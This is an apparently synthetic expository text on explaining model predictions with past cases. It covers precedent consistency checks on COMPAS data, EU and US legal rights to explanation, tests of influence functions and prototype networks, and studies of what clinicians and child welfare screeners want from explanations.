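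People can, however, challenge the institution that uses the model over how it treated earlier cases. Suppose the hospital arranges a nurse's visit for everyone it flags. Ben got a visit, but the new patient, who is older and has had as many admissions, did not. He can complain that the hospital treated him worse than someone with a weaker claim to a visit, and his complaint is equally strong whether or not Ben was later readmitted. To contest a decision this way, a person needs records of past decisions, but most of the case bases described so far store outcomes instead.

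With its threshold of 2.5, the hospital's formula flags Ben, Doris (who scores 3.5) and the new patient, but not Ann. These flags never break the rule, although the outcomes for Ben and Doris conflict. Flags based on any score that adds up features with fixed weights also never break the rule, as long as the comparison includes all of the features.

Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrated this by replacing the real outcomes in the reoffending data with risk labels from a short rule. The rule labels people high-risk if they are 20 or younger, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if they have more than three prior offences. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%. This was inevitable because under the rule, being younger or having more offences never changes a person's label from high-risk to low-risk. Still, the example shows that a case base of decisions can be consistent even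 when a case base of outcomes is very inconsistent.

Real decisions are harder to check. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues tested the scores that COMPAS gave to about 11,700 people. In their test, precedents limit what a person's score should be. Someone whose features are at least as serious as those of a person who scored 5, and no more serious than those of a person who scored 8, should score between 5 and 8. Across 27 versions of the test, consistency was between 0% and 14%. The researchers think this is probably because COMPAS also used information missing from the published data, such as a scale for drug problems. If so, a defendant who compared himself with others using only the published features would find many scores that only appeared unjust.

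The test became much more informative when the inputs were known. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. These recommendations were 84% consistent with the raw scores. The exceptions included two men:

| | Risk of missing court | Risk of reoffending | Risk of violent reoffending | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 21 | 0.14 | −0.95 | 3 |
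| Second man | 19 | 0.11 | −1.21 | 4 |

The second man had a lower risk on all three scores but a stricter recommendation. Van Woerkom and colleagues traced the problem to the step that converts raw scores to a scale from 1 to 10. The first man's 0.14 had become a 7, while the second man's 0.11 had become an 8. They could not tell whether the conversion was at fault or someone had entered the wrong raw scores. They believe nobody had noticed the discrepancy before, although many researchers had studied the dataset. The second man could have used the first man's case to demand an explanation without knowing how COMPAS works.

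An institution may have a good answer to such a demand. It may have used information that the comparison omits, it may have changed its policy, or the earlier decision may have been the mistaken one, in which case precedent shouldn't oblige a hospital to repeat it. But each answer gives the person a specific reason to examine and dispute, which a risk score doesn't. Some institutions also use precedent to make the decision. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention a system at the Dutch national police that uses this rule to help staff classify web shops.

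### What the law lets people demand

An affected person usually can't search the institution's records for a better precedent, so their access to one depends largely on what the law requires the institution to disclose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect them. If such a decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) lets the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Showing the person a similar case doesn't satisfy this right, because it isn't a human review. The person could cite a precedent in that review, but the Article doesn't require the reviewer to follow it.

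Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which a complex formula alone does not provide. It may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

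The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. A similar case from a separate case base would not meet this requirement, however convincing it was. A counterfactual example comes much closer to meeting it. For example, with two admissions instead of three, the new patient would have scored 2.4 and the model would not have flagged him. Real past cases also raise a privacy problem, because they contain other people's data. Under the same judgment, an organization that thinks an explanation would reveal third parties' protected data must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights.

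These GDPR rights may not apply when a doctor makes the decision and the model only advises her. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus that clinical AI must be explainable. They object that many arguments for explainability treat the use of an opaque model as automated decision-making.

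Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that people make with a model's help in listed high-risk uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits or credit. An affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A similar past case could help explain why the decision-maker followed the model, but it would not provide either explanation by itself, and someone would still have to say what the model contributed. Medical devices that count as high-risk only under product safety law fall outside the Article, so it may not cover the hospital's readmission model. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed high-risk duties, to December 2, 2027 for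 the listed uses. The right probably has little practical effect before then.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, whatever explanation it gives. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends describing the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language.

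Ben's record alone would not meet that standard, because the doctor could review his case thoroughly and still not know the basis of the recommendation. If the model predicts by counting outcomes among ten similar patients, their records are a large part of the basis, but she would also need to know how the software chose them and how accurate its predictions have been. Past cases can also support her review by showing whether her patient resembles the people in the data. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can appraise an opaque model this way, much as she would a drug trial. If the case base contains nobody like her patient, she has reason to discount the prediction.

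## Tests on real datasets without human users

A hospital can find many of the faults in a case-based explanation before any doctor sees it. To do this, the hospital needs the model, the case base, and records of new patients whose outcomes are already known. It can use these tests to answer three questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Faithfulness*: do the cases reflect the model? | Replace the trained model with one whose parameters are random, and rank the stored cases again | Correlation between the two rankings (1 means the method ignores the model) |
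| *Stability*: do the cases stay the same under small changes? | Add slight noise to the new patient's record, or retrain the model on the same data | Share of the displayed cases that stay the same |
| *Sufficiency*: do the cases carry enough information to predict the outcome? | Predict the outcome from the displayed cases alone | Accuracy, compared with the model's and with a simple guess |

Exemplars need to be compared with the simple guess that every patient will have the most common outcome. Suppose 75 of 100 patients stay out of hospital, so predicting that for everyone is right 75 times. If the model is right about 80 patients and a majority vote of three exemplars is right about 70, the exemplars do worse than the simple guess, even though they seem to hold most of the information.

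An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the others. Software that showed the same three patients to every doctor would be perfectly stable, but neither faithful nor sufficient. An unstable explanation may still be faithful if the model itself reacts strongly to slight noise.

### Do the cases reflect the model?

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 ways of finding the training case most relevant to a new one. The six datasets contained handwritten digits, small photographs, questions, news articles and two tables of numbers, none of them medical. The researchers trained logistic regression models and neural networks, ranked the training cases for 500 test cases, and repeated the procedure ten times.

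They ran three tests. The first is the comparison with a random model described above. In the second, the top-ranked case should belong to the class the model predicted. For the third, they randomly merged the classes into two. For example, cats and trucks might form one class, and frogs and ships the other. The top-ranked case for a cat should then be another cat, not a truck.

| How the method compares two cases | Random model | Same class | Same original class |
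|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance between last-layer embeddings | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine between last-layer embeddings | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine between embeddings from all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine between gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

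Distance between raw inputs was bound to fail the first test because it never uses the model. The software that showed Patient A would also have failed, because it matched patients on features that the model ignored. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the ranking depends on the model in some way, not that the top-ranked case had anything to do with the prediction.

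Influence functions did badly on the other two tests because they give high scores to cases with long gradients. Suppose one training case has a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with the new patient's gradient, meaning the two barely point the same way. Another has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Multiplying length by cosine gives the first case 5 and the second 0.9. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions kept selecting a few images with long gradients, whatever the class of the new image. They recommend using the cosine between gradients, which avoids this problem because it ignores length.

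That recommendation needs some care, because the 99.6% is partly built into the method, since a training case's gradient depends on its label. The researchers also acknowledge that the same-class test measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Software that hid every case from another class would score 100%, yet a faithful method should be able to show such cases when they influence a prediction. Koh and Liang, for example, found photographs of dogs that helped a network to recognise a fish.

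### How accurate are influence estimates?

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training case were missing, so researchers can check them by removing the case and retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for image networks of different sizes. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining.

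| Network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

ResNet-50's correlation on photographs fell to 0.09 for a test image with a mid-range loss. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images tested.

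The estimates also depended on training choices that a doctor would not know about. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. But for ResNet-18 on the small photographs, weight decay lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.42.

Part of the trouble may lie in the check. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model slightly longer on all of its images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, make a broader version of this argument. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network size. They also object to two parts of the procedure:

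- Rank correlation can mislead. In one of their examples it was about 0.85 even though the estimates differed greatly from the true changes in loss.
- To save time, researchers usually retrain from the existing parameters instead of from scratch. On handwritten digits, the test loss jumped about during this retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum that the formula assumes.

Basu and colleagues had compared the shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, so the second objection may not apply everywhere. Epifano and colleagues also found poor correlations in their larger image networks. They conclude that there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. But if the check is as flawed as they say, there is also little evidence that the explanations are accurate. A hospital would need such evidence before showing the explanations to doctors.

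*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposed a different quantity for the estimates to match. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes it as the effect of changing the loss on one training case while penalising any movement away from the current model's parameters and predictions. This is a reasonable way to study a model, but a doctor could learn only how the current model would shift if it had to fit Patient A less closely, not what the score would have been if Patient A had never been in the data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

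Another problem is that two models trained on the same records can differ by chance, because they started from different random parameters or saw the records in a different order. *f-INE* (2025) found that this alone caused large differences in a single training case's influence score. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a particular model would have behaved with different data. A patient who contests a score of 38% is asking about the one model the hospital used. To answer that question, MAGIC holds the random choices fixed, so that only the weights of the training cases vary.

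An average can also hide an important effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found training examples that drastically changed the spread of a model's outputs across training runs without necessarily changing the mean. The paper also justifies influence functions mathematically without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

A common remedy for unstable rankings is to run an attribution method several times and average the scores, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but not necessarily more faithful. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared rankings across random seeds and training checkpoints, for models of tabular data trained on synthetic tasks. Influence functions scored 0.85 for stability and embedding similarity scored 0.70.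 According to the paper, two methods can each give reproducible rankings and still disagree about which training tasks matter.

### Noise that people barely notice

ProtoPNet predicts from the same similarity scores it displays. But a user who sees two bird heads side by side with a high score will assume the score is high because the heads look alike.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that this assumption can fail. They trained ProtoPNets on photographs of birds, then added noise designed to move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. The noise changed each colour value by at most about 3% of its range, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but matched the stomach in the altered one, with a higher similarity. The network still named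 the right species.

They then tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a success if the noise moved any of the five strongest prototypes. It succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

Somebody has to design such noise with access to the model, so it is unlikely to occur in a hospital by accident. In the second, more worrying experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which look almost the same as the originals. The networks learned to use the compression. On uncompressed photographs, the similarity scores of the strongest prototypes dropped sharply, and accuracy fell from about 81% to between 45% and 50%. A user could not have seen from the screen that the compression mattered. Something similar could happen if most of the cancer scans in a case base came from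 one clinic with an unusual scanner.

The researchers tried a repair for each problem:

- *Training on images with designed noise* cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy.
- *Compressing half of the training images at random*, whatever the species, made the similarity scores much less erratic but did not fully solve the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was within two points of the accuracy of ordinary ProtoPNets.

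The easier repair works only if developers know which irrelevant difference to randomize. For example, they can vary image compression, but they may not know that two clinics position patients differently.

Other papers have turned the critique into routine measurements. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) uses photographs in which people have marked the parts of each bird. Its *consistency* score is the percentage of prototypes that match the same part, such as the head, across different images. Its *stability* score is the percentage that still match the same part after noise is added. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adds measures of how far a prototype's best match moves and how much its rank changes.

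Newer designs do better on these scores, but the scores are still not high. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reported gains over earlier methods of up to 9.4 points in consistency and 23.7 in stability. *OPAL* (2026) had a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9, the second-best result on both among the methods it compared. This means about half of its prototypes do not consistently match one part of a bird. Removing two of OPAL's components barely changed its accuracy but markedly lowered its consistency and stability, so a hospital can't infer from a model's accuracy that its prototypes are sound.

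Results from a single training run can also be misleading. In one run on tuberculosis X-rays, the strongest response of GRAPE, the chest X-ray model, fell inside the marked lesion 14.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the prototype model it extends. Khanbayov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models over several runs.

### A synthetic dataset with known attributes

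Scores like these require someone to mark the parts of every image, which is expensive for scans because only specialists can do it. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FunnyNodules*, avoid the problem by generating the images. Their software draws abstract shapes that resemble lung nodules and sets six attributes of each: roundness, spikes, edge sharpness, size, brightness and internal structure. A fixed rule turns the attributes into a diagnosis from 1 to 5.

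They tested two of their group's own networks, HierViT and Proto-Caps, which explain a diagnosis by showing one training image, called a prototype, for each attribute. If the network predicts that a nodule is very spiky, for example, it shows a very spiky nodule from the training data. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images for which the prototype had the right attribute value.

| | HierViT | Proto-Caps |
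|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Spikes | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Edge sharpness | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| Size | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Brightness | 100% | 99.5% |
| Internal structure | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| Diagnosis, predicted from the prototypes alone | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Diagnosis, predicted by the full model | 99.7% | 100% |

The scoring is generous because a value counts as right if it is within one point on the five-point scale, except for internal structure, which is either present or absent. Always answering 3 would score 60% if all five values were equally common. Even with this scoring, Proto-Caps showed a nodule of clearly the wrong size about one time in seven.

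The last two rows measure sufficiency. Predicting from the prototypes alone lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so in this dataset the prototypes contain nearly all the information needed for the diagnosis.

The synthetic images can also show whether a model has learned the right rule. Gallée and colleagues changed one attribute at a time. Going from no spikes to marked spikes should raise the diagnosis by 1.4 points on average, and HierViT raised it by 1.6. Roundness was harder because its effect reverses when a nodule has internal structure, and the models captured the effect only for nodules without internal structure. A network can therefore show a prototype with the right roundness and still use roundness wrongly in its diagnosis.

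Developers can't use real scans to settle whether a model uses features such as roundness correctly. Radiologists may disagree about how spiky a nodule is, nobody knows the exact rule that connects its appearance to cancer, and nobody can make a patient's nodule rounder while keeping everything else about it the same. Synthetic images avoid these problems, but Gallée and colleagues stress that a good score on them is little evidence of how a model will perform on scans. A bad score is more useful, because a model that misuses roundness when the images are simple and the rule is fixed gives a developer good reason to check for the same fault in real data.

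### What public agencies need from a test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) have worked on more than a hundred projects for government agencies and non-profits. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, they draw on that experience to describe three ways a standard test can give the wrong answer on data about public services.

Circumstances change over time, so developers should train a model on earlier records and test it on later ones. The usual method, dividing records at random, lets the model learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict.

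*Information from the future.* A record can contain facts that nobody knew when the prediction was due. One of their examples is a system that predicts which police officers will be involved in an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force. Investigators may decide that an incident was unjustified long after it happened. If the training data include that decision, the model will perform better in tests than in use.

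An agency can usually help only a fixed number of people, k. One mental health programme could reach 200 people at a time, and one team of housing inspectors could visit about 300 buildings a month. The relevant measure is *precision at k*, the share of the k highest-ranked people who have the outcome. Suppose 500 people in a county will have a crisis and the programme can help 200. A model that places 100 of the 500 in its top 200 has a precision of 50%, and one that places 60 there has a precision of 30%. The second model could still have the higher AUROC if it ranks people outside the top 200 better, but the programme can't reach those people.

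These demands apply to the displayed cases as well as to the model. A fair test should use only cases whose outcomes were known on the day of the prediction. If the outcome is reoffending within two years, nobody released in the two years before the prediction can yet count as not having reoffended. Some of them have already reoffended, but adding only those people would make reoffending look more common than it is. The case base should also exclude other records of the person being assessed. Otherwise, a patient's nearest neighbour could be her own later admission, which would wrongly appear to be strong evidence.

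Tests should also concentrate on the people near the top of the list, because theirs are the predictions an agency will have to explain. Basu and colleagues found that, even within one small network, the rank correlation for influence estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so a good average over everyone could hide poor explanations for the 200 people at the top.

Few tests of example-based methods seem to come close to this standard. Amarasinghe and colleagues complain that, with few exceptions, researchers design explanation methods for benchmark problems and do not test them in realistic settings. They don't count how many example-based studies meet their demands. But in the main experiments above, Hanawa, Basu, Hoffmann, Gallée and their colleagues neither split the data by time nor measured precision at k. Omitting these steps is understandable for digits, birds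 and synthetic nodules, but it leaves an agency without the figures it needs. The retailer that tried ProtoDash came closer, because its result amounts to a precision of 83% at k = 100, measured on later events, but this tested the ranking and not whether the displayed customers explained anything.

Even a test that met every demand could not show whether past cases help anyone make better decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that looks for homes with lead hazards. If 5% of all homes have a hazard and 30% of the homes the model picks do, an agency that inspects 100 of its picks will find 30 hazards, compared with five if it chose at random. Past cases would help if they led the inspector to skip some of the 70 homes without hazards and visit others further down the list, but they would do harm if reassuring cases led her to skip some of the 30 homes with hazards. The same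 display, with the same scores for faithfulness, stability and sufficiency, could have either effect, so the agency would have to try it with inspectors.

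## What clinicians and public officials say they need

Developers can ask inspectors or doctors what they want to see before testing past cases on them. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

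Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight doctors, eight nurses and a physician assistant about CONCERN, a real system they worked with. It shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient's risk of deteriorating in hospital. Its predictions depend partly on how often nurses write notes and record vital signs, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees.

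### What clinicians want to know about a prediction

Clinicians in all three studies wanted to know which facts produced a prediction. Those in Toronto wanted to compare the reasons behind a prediction with their own, and to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Past cases alone don't meet this need, but they could help with several of the clinicians' other questions.

Clinicians wanted to know when the model fails. Those in Toronto didn't expect a perfect model, and would accept errors if they understood the reason, such as a missing part of the patient's history. A doctor who used CONCERN described a similar error, in which the software marked a patient yellow because nurses were documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. If the software could show an earlier patient who was marked yellow for the same reason and stayed well, the doctor might recognise the false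 alarm sooner. The software would have to match patients by how nurses documented their care, rather than by diagnosis or age, and include patients the model had been wrong about.

Clinicians also doubted that models had learned from enough patients like theirs. One doctor described someone with infections in a rib, a shoulder and a knee at once, and thought no training data would contain many such people. The same doctor said a tool trained only on intensive care patients would be useful only in intensive care. Past cases are well suited to checking this. If the nearest patient in the case base has only one infected joint, the doctor can see how far the model is extrapolating, which she could not learn from a list of influential features.

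The studies differ on whether clinicians want a certainty score. The Toronto clinicians did, and suggested that software could stay silent unless the model was very sure, because constant alarms wear staff down. Nobody whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed asked for a score, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they said it would help. The researchers suggest that people who use a real system judge it mainly by whether it agrees with their own impression of the patient. This is a poor way to judge a warning system, because a warning is most valuable when it contradicts the impression of a clinician who has noticed nothing. Past cases could give her a second way to judge the warning, but only if the display includes patients with each outcome.

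Finally, clinicians wanted to know what they could do in response to a prediction. Some CONCERN users wanted a rule that tied each score to an action, while others were happy with a reason to look at the chart again. Some clinicians in Toronto wanted to see what colleagues had done for similar patients and how it had turned out. To show them this, a record would need to include treatments and their dates as well as features and an outcome.

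The Toronto clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with diagnosis, but the idea did not appeal to them for intensive care or the emergency department, where they have little time. They also questioned what "similar" means, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) likewise reports that clinicians worry about how AI tools will fit into their work.

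Radiologists seem more used to the idea of using past cases. Of the 46 whom Ketabi and colleagues surveyed, 15 said that examples of similar patients helped them decide in most cases, and another 18 said that they sometimes did. This partly supports the old claim that doctors reason from earlier patients. But 44 of the 46 point to features of the image when they explain a diagnosis to a colleague. When asked what makes a model explainable, 70% of the trainees and 86% of the radiologists with more than ten years' experience chose a focus on relevant features. Some in both groups chose representative cases. Counterfactual examples were the least popular option, at 33%.

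Past cases can also affect whether clinicians trust a system. One doctor told Schwartz and colleagues that stories from coworkers would matter a lot, for example if the system had helped them notice early that a patient was deteriorating. These stories are about the tool's performance, not the doctor's current patient, and they are a biased sample. Staff will remember when a high-risk warning saved a patient, but may never learn that a low-risk rating delayed someone's care. The interviews may also have been biased, because participants knew that the interviewer worked with the CONCERN team and may have held back criticism.

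### Past patients against other explanations

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) showed clinicians actual examples of similar patients, whereas most of these studies had them judge only the idea. Hou and Wang trained a language model on intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 to predict from admission notes whether patients would die in hospital. They then recruited 32 American practitioners through Upwork, a freelancing site. Nurses made up 78.1% of the group and doctors only 9.4%, so the results mostly reflect nurses' views.

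Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation, then ranked them.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | Reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4, a language model from 2023 | 15 |
| LIME | The note, with highlights on words whose removal changed the prediction | 12 |
| Similar patients | The notes of three past patients, with matching and non-matching terms in different colours | 5 (the remainder) |
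| Attention | The note, with highlights on the words that the model weighted most heavily | 0 |

Participants liked explanations that show similar patients least for use in practice. The paper gives these explanations an average rank of 4 out of 4, which must be rounded if five participants ranked them first. Yet many more participants said that seeing similar patients increased their trust than said the same about either method that highlights words, and only free-text rationales did about as well. Seven participants also described clinical uses for similar patients, such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis.

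Reading time may explain why people trusted this display but did not want to use it. Three admission notes take far longer to read than a few highlighted words, and one participant said highlights save time that clinicians need. Hou and Wang did not test this explanation. The matches could also have been better, and 14 participants wanted improvements. One pointed out that different notes describe the same event in different words, which could stop the software from finding a good match. The researchers say they had little labelled data to teach the software what makes two patients similar, so a better version might have ranked higher.

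The increase in trust is not clearly good, because the software retrieved only patients who had the predicted outcome. About 10% of the patients in the training data had died, so when the model predicted a death, the software left out the other 90%. This hides any evidence against the prediction, so the display can raise trust in a wrong prediction as easily as in a right one.

Clinicians also had limited reason to trust the mortality model. It classified 87.9% of the test patients correctly, but 89.6% of all test patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right slightly more often, though it would have missed every death.

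The similar patients also did not come directly from the model that made the prediction. Hou and Wang searched for them using embeddings from a separate copy of the language model, which they had tuned both to recognise similar notes and to predict death. The favourite explanation was even further removed from the original model, because GPT-4 wrote it. GPT-4 received the note and the other model's prediction, and gave reasons for and against that prediction. These reasons may be medically sound, but they do not explain how the other model reached its answer.

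Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians have "a strong preference" for explanations that replicate clinical reasoning, and give similar patients as an example. The rankings in their study support this for free-text rationales but not for similar patients, whose best result was on trust. Their suggestion of combining the two is more promising, though no participant saw such a combination. A rationale could show the nurse which facts matter, and past patients could supply the evidence that participants found missing from the rationales.

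In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) tested three other types of explanation on 39 nurses and doctors. Their model predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Participants rated their agreement that each explanation increased their trust, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

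| Explanation | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 |
| Counterfactual example | 0.37 |
| Rule ("if lactate is above 1.4 and ..., then high risk") | 0.30 |

Feature attribution was rated highest, but only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated the three types again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant.

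Brown and colleagues did not show past patients as an explanation, so their results can't show whether clinicians would prefer past patients to feature attributions. The software did use past patients' data to make the counterfactual examples. It lowered a patient's predicted risk by replacing some of her readings, such as her heart rate, with readings from patients in the training data. Participants saw the new readings but not the patients they came from.

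Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 wanted only the few most important features instead of a full list. A hospital would meet both wishes better by showing a short list of features beside one or two past cases than by showing three complete admission notes.

### What past cases could do for public agencies

Public agencies have a wider range of users than hospital wards. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish four groups: the developers of a model, the senior officials or regulators who decide whether to use it, the staff who act on its predictions, and the people those actions affect. They also describe five uses for explanations.

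| Use | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in the model | Developers |
| Deciding whether to trust and adopt the model | Senior officials, regulators and staff |
| Deciding whether to act on a prediction | Staff |
| Choosing what kind of help to offer | Staff |
| Appealing a decision or getting a better one next time | People affected |

Developers could use past cases to find faults that a list of features might not reveal. In Koh and Liang's hospital readmission test, influence scores identified the four children whose records caused the model's errors. Past cases could also show that a model relies on information that would not be available at the time of prediction. For the model that flags police officers at risk of an adverse incident, the most similar past officer's record might contain a finding that investigators reached after the prediction was due, and a developer who checked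 the dates would notice.

A police chief deciding whether to adopt the model needs a broader view of it. Amarasinghe and colleagues say explanations should show such officials what kinds of people receive high and low scores. A set of prototypes could do this, but a few successes chosen by the vendor could not, because even a poor model has some.

Staff who act on predictions need to know which ones are wrong. In the lead-hazard example, 70% of the homes the model picks have no hazard. Past cases would help an inspector only if they led her to skip homes that are less likely to have a hazard than the homes she visits instead. Suppose she skips ten of the model's picks and visits the next ten homes on the list, which each have a 20% chance of a hazard. On average, she would find two hazards in those homes. She would miss one if the homes she skipped each had a 10% chance, but three if the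 past cases were no help and she skipped picks at random.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that staff making this decision may want to know how the model behaves on similar examples. Past cases can show this if each one includes both the model's prediction and what the inspector found. For a flagged home, the most informative past case might be a similar home that the model also flagged but that turned out to be safe.

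Perhaps the best use of past cases in this list is choosing what help to offer. A model may predict that a student won't graduate on time, but the cause could be a difficult course, bullying, transport, illness or family duties, and each requires different help. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that staff may want the history of interventions for similar people. A counsellor might see that another student with the same long journey to school began to attend regularly after getting a bus pass. This requires records of the help that students received, and software that matches students on the cause of their difficulties, because two students with the same grades and risk score may need different help.

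Past cases are less useful to the people whom predictions affect. Amarasinghe and colleagues say they need to find errors in their data and learn what they could change. A police officer who sees a similar colleague's record learns little about whether his own is correct. A counterfactual example can show him what would lower his score, but this helps only if he can change it, which may be true of a debt but not of his age. If he wants to contest the decision, an a fortiori case would help him more, such as a colleague with a worse record whom the department did not flag.

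### Why child welfare screeners rejected similar cases

One research group offered past cases as explanations to public officials, who rejected them. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The county was introducing a model that scores each child from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

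The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on each report, mostly listing the factors that made abuse more or less likely, and then took a minute or two to decide. In a later session, three teams reviewed old reports with the model's score. They tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with their intuition, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

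Zytek and colleagues then designed five possible displays. One of them, Similar Cases, used timelines to show each referral, investigation and removal in past cases where the child had a similar record. In early interviews, some screeners had wanted to see similar cases, while others thought they would be too much information. When the screeners saw the design, they objected that their profession discourages basing decisions on past cases that seem similar, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers left the display out of their formal study.

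Such a prophecy could fulfil itself if screeners investigate a family because the authorities removed children from similar families. Investigators may then find grounds for removal that nobody would otherwise have looked for. If the authorities remove the children, that removal enters the case base and makes the next similar family look riskier. The score has the same problem because the model learned from past removals, so leaving out Similar Cases, which had made the problem visible, did not solve it.

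The design also had a technical weakness because it gave every factor equal weight when it searched for similar children. Many of the model's 461 factors had little or no effect on the score, so the search could have matched children on facts that the model did not use, as the hospital's software did with Patient A. Better matching would have made the cases reflect the model more accurately, but it would not have resolved the screeners' objection to reasoning from similar families at all. County officials did see a use for the display after decisions, when reviewing unusual predictions.

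In the formal study, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists without screening experience used the other four displays. They read real descriptions of past reports, with names changed and artificial data for the model's factors. After each case, they decided whether to investigate and said which displays had helped.

| Display | Screeners: helpful in | Non-experts: helpful in |
|---|---|---|
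| Factors that raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% of cases |
| What the score would be if some factors changed | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past children with the same score, and how many the authorities removed | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Importance of each factor to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

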